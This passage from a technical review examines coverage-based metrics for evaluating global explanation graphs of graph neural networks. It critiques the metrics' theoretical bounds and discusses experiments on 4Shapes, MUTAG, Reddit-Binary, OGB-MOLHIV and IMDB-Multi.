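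The same example contradicts a proposed rule for when to stop generating graphs. Under the rule, adding explanation graphs can lower the stand-in's risk by at most a quarter of the coverage they add. The explanation graph at 0.6 already covers the whole class, since 0.9 is only 0.3 away. With that graph alone, every real graph gets the same code and the stand-in's risk is 0.0225. The second explanation graph adds no coverage but lowers the risk to 0. The proof of the rule subtracts one upper bound from another, which does not limit the difference between the risks.

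Another theorem promises a minimum coverage for the first t explanation graphs:

α_t ≥ K · GGA − (K − t) · Coverage.

For A and B in the ten-graph example, the formula would guarantee a coverage of 3 × 0.667 − 0.8 = 1.2, or 120 percent. Dividing its right-hand side by t corrects it and gives a minimum of 0.6, consistent with the actual coverage of 0.7.

In their experiments, Saha and Bandyopadhyay measure angles between embeddings instead of distances, because distances depend on how the embeddings are scaled. The best radius is then 2 arcsin(1/(4L)) for L of at least 1/4, or 29 degrees for L = 1. The proof of this angular bound applies the last layer to embeddings rescaled to length 1, but the real classifier uses their full length. For example, if a one-number embedding z gives a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−z)), graphs with z = 1 and z = 5 have probabilities of 0.73 and 0.99, yet the angle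 between them is 0. The angular bound therefore does not apply to an ordinary classifier, even for the stand-in.

The three measures still describe where the explanation graphs lie relative to the class, but experiments would have to show whether that is informative.

### Tests with known patterns

Saha and Bandyopadhyay built a dataset called 4Shapes by attaching stars, lollipops, grids or trees to random graphs, with one shape per class. The classifier was 93 percent accurate. For each class, they made a good explanation set of five bare shapes and a bad set of five random graphs with no shape attached. The good sets had higher Coverage in all four classes and higher class probabilities in three.

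In the remaining class, the random graphs had the higher probability but much lower Coverage. Saha and Bandyopadhyay suspected that the classifier chose this class whenever it found none of the other three shapes. They tried random graphs of another kind, and the classifier assigned those to the same class with high confidence. This class was a default, like the non-mutagenic class in Wang and Shen's experiments.

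They present this as a success for Coverage, because it flagged the random graphs as unlike the class. But if the classifier relies only on the absence of other shapes, the good set is misleading, because its graphs suggest that the classifier relies on the class's own shape. In that case, the good set got the higher Coverage because its graphs resemble the data, even though they misrepresent the classifier's rule.

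The test for mode collapse is more convincing. Saha and Bandyopadhyay merged the four classes into two, one for graphs containing a star or a lollipop and one for graphs containing a grid or a tree. Each class had two sets of explanations, one showing both shapes and one showing only stars or only grids. The average class probabilities were too similar to tell the sets apart, but the sets with both shapes had much higher Coverage. The sets with one shape had high Overlap, and their Coverage soon stopped growing as the program added graphs. Coverage also partly answers Lu and colleagues' objection that searching for high probabilities misses partly learned patterns, because it counts every graph the classifier assigns to the class, including those assigned with low confidence.

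Two further checks provide weaker evidence. On 4Shapes, sets with higher Coverage had a smaller Wasserstein distance from the class (roughly, how far the points in one set must move, on average, to match the other). But both measures use the same embeddings, so some agreement is inevitable. Saha and Bandyopadhyay also drew 1,000 sets of ten random points in the embedding space and found that Coverage, GGA and Overlap varied fairly independently. Some sets did well on all three, but the points may not correspond to real graphs.

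### Three explainers on four real datasets

Saha and Bandyopadhyay then generated ten explanation graphs per class with XGNN, GNNInterpreter and PAGE. Besides MUTAG and Reddit-Binary, they used IMDB-Multi, which contains 1,500 networks of actors from three film genres, and OGB-MOLHIV, which contains 41,127 molecules labeled by whether they inhibit HIV. Each table cell shows Coverage followed by the average class probability. The margin is half the width of the 95 percent confidence interval for Coverage.

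| Class | XGNN | GNNInterpreter | PAGE | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG, mutagenic | 0.773 / 0.966 | 0.411 / 0.987 | 0.778 / 0.992 | 0.117 |
| MUTAG, non-mutagenic | 0.885 / 1.000 | 0.599 / 1.000 | 0.823 / 0.926 | 0.185 |
| Reddit-Binary, class 0 | 0 / 0.003 | 0.864 / 0.844 | 0.799 / 0.776 | 0.051 |
| Reddit-Binary, class 1 | 0 / 0.357 | 0.772 / 0.975 | 0.575 / 0.745 | 0.038 |
| OGB-MOLHIV, HIV | not run | 0.812 / 0.449 | 0.737 / 0.578 | 0.117 |
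| OGB-MOLHIV, non-HIV | not run | 0.431 / 0.929 | 0.311 / 0.937 | 0.013 |
| IMDB-Multi, class 0 | 0 / 0.499 | 0.911 / 0.650 | 0.947 / 0.955 | 0.018 |
| IMDB-Multi, class 1 | 0 / 0.544 | 0.956 / 0.754 | 0.996 / 0.856 | 0.077 |
| IMDB-Multi, class 2 | 0 / 0.508 | 0.976 / 0.711 | 0.966 / 0.855 | 0.062 |

The margin is √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) for n graphs, with δ = 0.05. The 0.018 margin for IMDB-Multi is probably a misprint, since it would require about 5,700 graphs. The margin given for GGA in the same class implies that it should be about 0.048.

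For the mutagenic class, the graphs generated by GNNInterpreter and PAGE have nearly equal class probabilities (0.987 and 0.992), but PAGE covers 78 percent of the class and GNNInterpreter covers 41 percent. The confidence intervals do not overlap. For the non-mutagenic class, XGNN and GNNInterpreter both reach a class probability of 1.000. XGNN has higher Coverage (0.885 versus 0.599), but the confidence intervals overlap. On IMDB-Multi, GNNInterpreter and PAGE have similar Coverage, but PAGE has higher class probabilities in all three classes.

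The intervals reflect only the limited number of real graphs, not the variation between searches, which was large when Vasilcoiu and colleagues ran GNNInterpreter with 100 seeds. Another ten graphs from the same method could therefore have quite different Coverage.

Saha and Bandyopadhyay attribute GNNInterpreter's low Coverage on MUTAG to its disconnected and chemically invalid graphs. By contrast, XGNN enforces valence, and PAGE takes connected pieces from real molecules. The explanation is plausible, but the three methods differ in many other ways, and the experiment did not include XGNN without the valence rule. The low Coverage is also surprising because GNNInterpreter's objective includes a similarity term, though Vasilcoiu and colleagues found that this term had little effect on MUTAG.

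XGNN produced only single nodes or short lines on Reddit-Binary and IMDB-Multi. Its Coverage was 0 on both datasets, so the radius is at least narrow enough to exclude some graphs.

On IMDB-Multi, Overlap was 9.000 for all three classes with PAGE and for two with GNNInterpreter, so every covered graph was within reach of all ten explanation graphs. Any one of the ten would have covered just as much. Saha and Bandyopadhyay conclude that a few motifs are enough to explain these classes. The high Overlap could also mean that the classifier maps most of a class to nearly the same direction, in which case Coverage would be a poor measure of the variety of patterns. They report 83.5 percent accuracy for this classifier, whereas Proszewska and Siddharth (2026), in *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs*, measured 44 to 45 percent for five kinds of GNN on the same dataset. The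 higher figure may have been measured partly on training data.

The HIV class shows the opposite mismatch between Coverage and class probability. GNNInterpreter's graphs cover 81 percent of the class, but their average probability of belonging to it is below one half. Only about 4 percent of the molecules in the dataset inhibit HIV, and Saha and Bandyopadhyay suspect that the classifier memorized individual molecules instead of learning a pattern. To test this, they took 50 molecules that the classifier had assigned to the HIV class and deleted random atoms. After one deletion, 67 percent of the molecules changed class, and after three, 94 percent did. The predictions are fragile, but this doesn't prove memorization, because deleting an atom can also break a molecule apart or remove a pattern the classifier uses. A comparison with the non-HIV class would not settle the question if the classifier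 predicts that class by default.

### Close in the embedding space

Coverage is measured in the network's embedding space, so an odd-looking graph can cover real ones if the network represents them similarly. Examples of such inputs include Xu and colleagues' metamers, and the nearly complete graph and chain of atoms that Yue and colleagues found for the non-mutagenic class. Both graphs' embeddings are less than 26 degrees from the average embedding of that class. With L = 1, the coverage radius is 29 degrees, so either graph would cover any molecule whose embedding is close to the average.

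This is partly desirable, because an explanation should reflect how the network groups graphs, even if a chemist would group them differently. But a person has to interpret the explanation graph by looking at it, and Coverage does not indicate which of the graph's features the network responded to.

Another way to measure coverage is to compare the graphs directly. In *Global Counterfactual Explainer for Graph Neural Networks*, Huang, Kosan and colleagues (2022) look for a small set of graphs that show how to change a prediction. They define coverage as the share of input graphs that can be turned into one of these graphs with few edits, such as adding an edge or relabeling a node. They divide the number of edits by the total number of nodes and edges in both graphs. Turning a ring of six identical nodes into two triangles takes four edits, which gives a distance of 4/24 = 0.17, whereas the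 distance between the two graphs in the embedding space is 0.

Edit distance would expose many of the strange graphs that Coverage accepts, but it gives every edit the same weight. Removing one edge from a House-X motif moves the graph to another class, yet it counts the same as removing an edge that the classifier ignores.

Proszewska and Siddharth test more directly whether a network uses its explanation graphs. They study networks that compare each input with learned graphs or prototypes, alter these graphs or prototypes, and check whether the explanations of single predictions change. The explanations often hardly changed, which suggests that the networks made little use of the learned graphs or prototypes. The test is possible only because these are part of the network. For a graph generated after training, the nearest equivalent is to alter the graph and run the classifier again, as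 Wang and Shen did with their false motifs.
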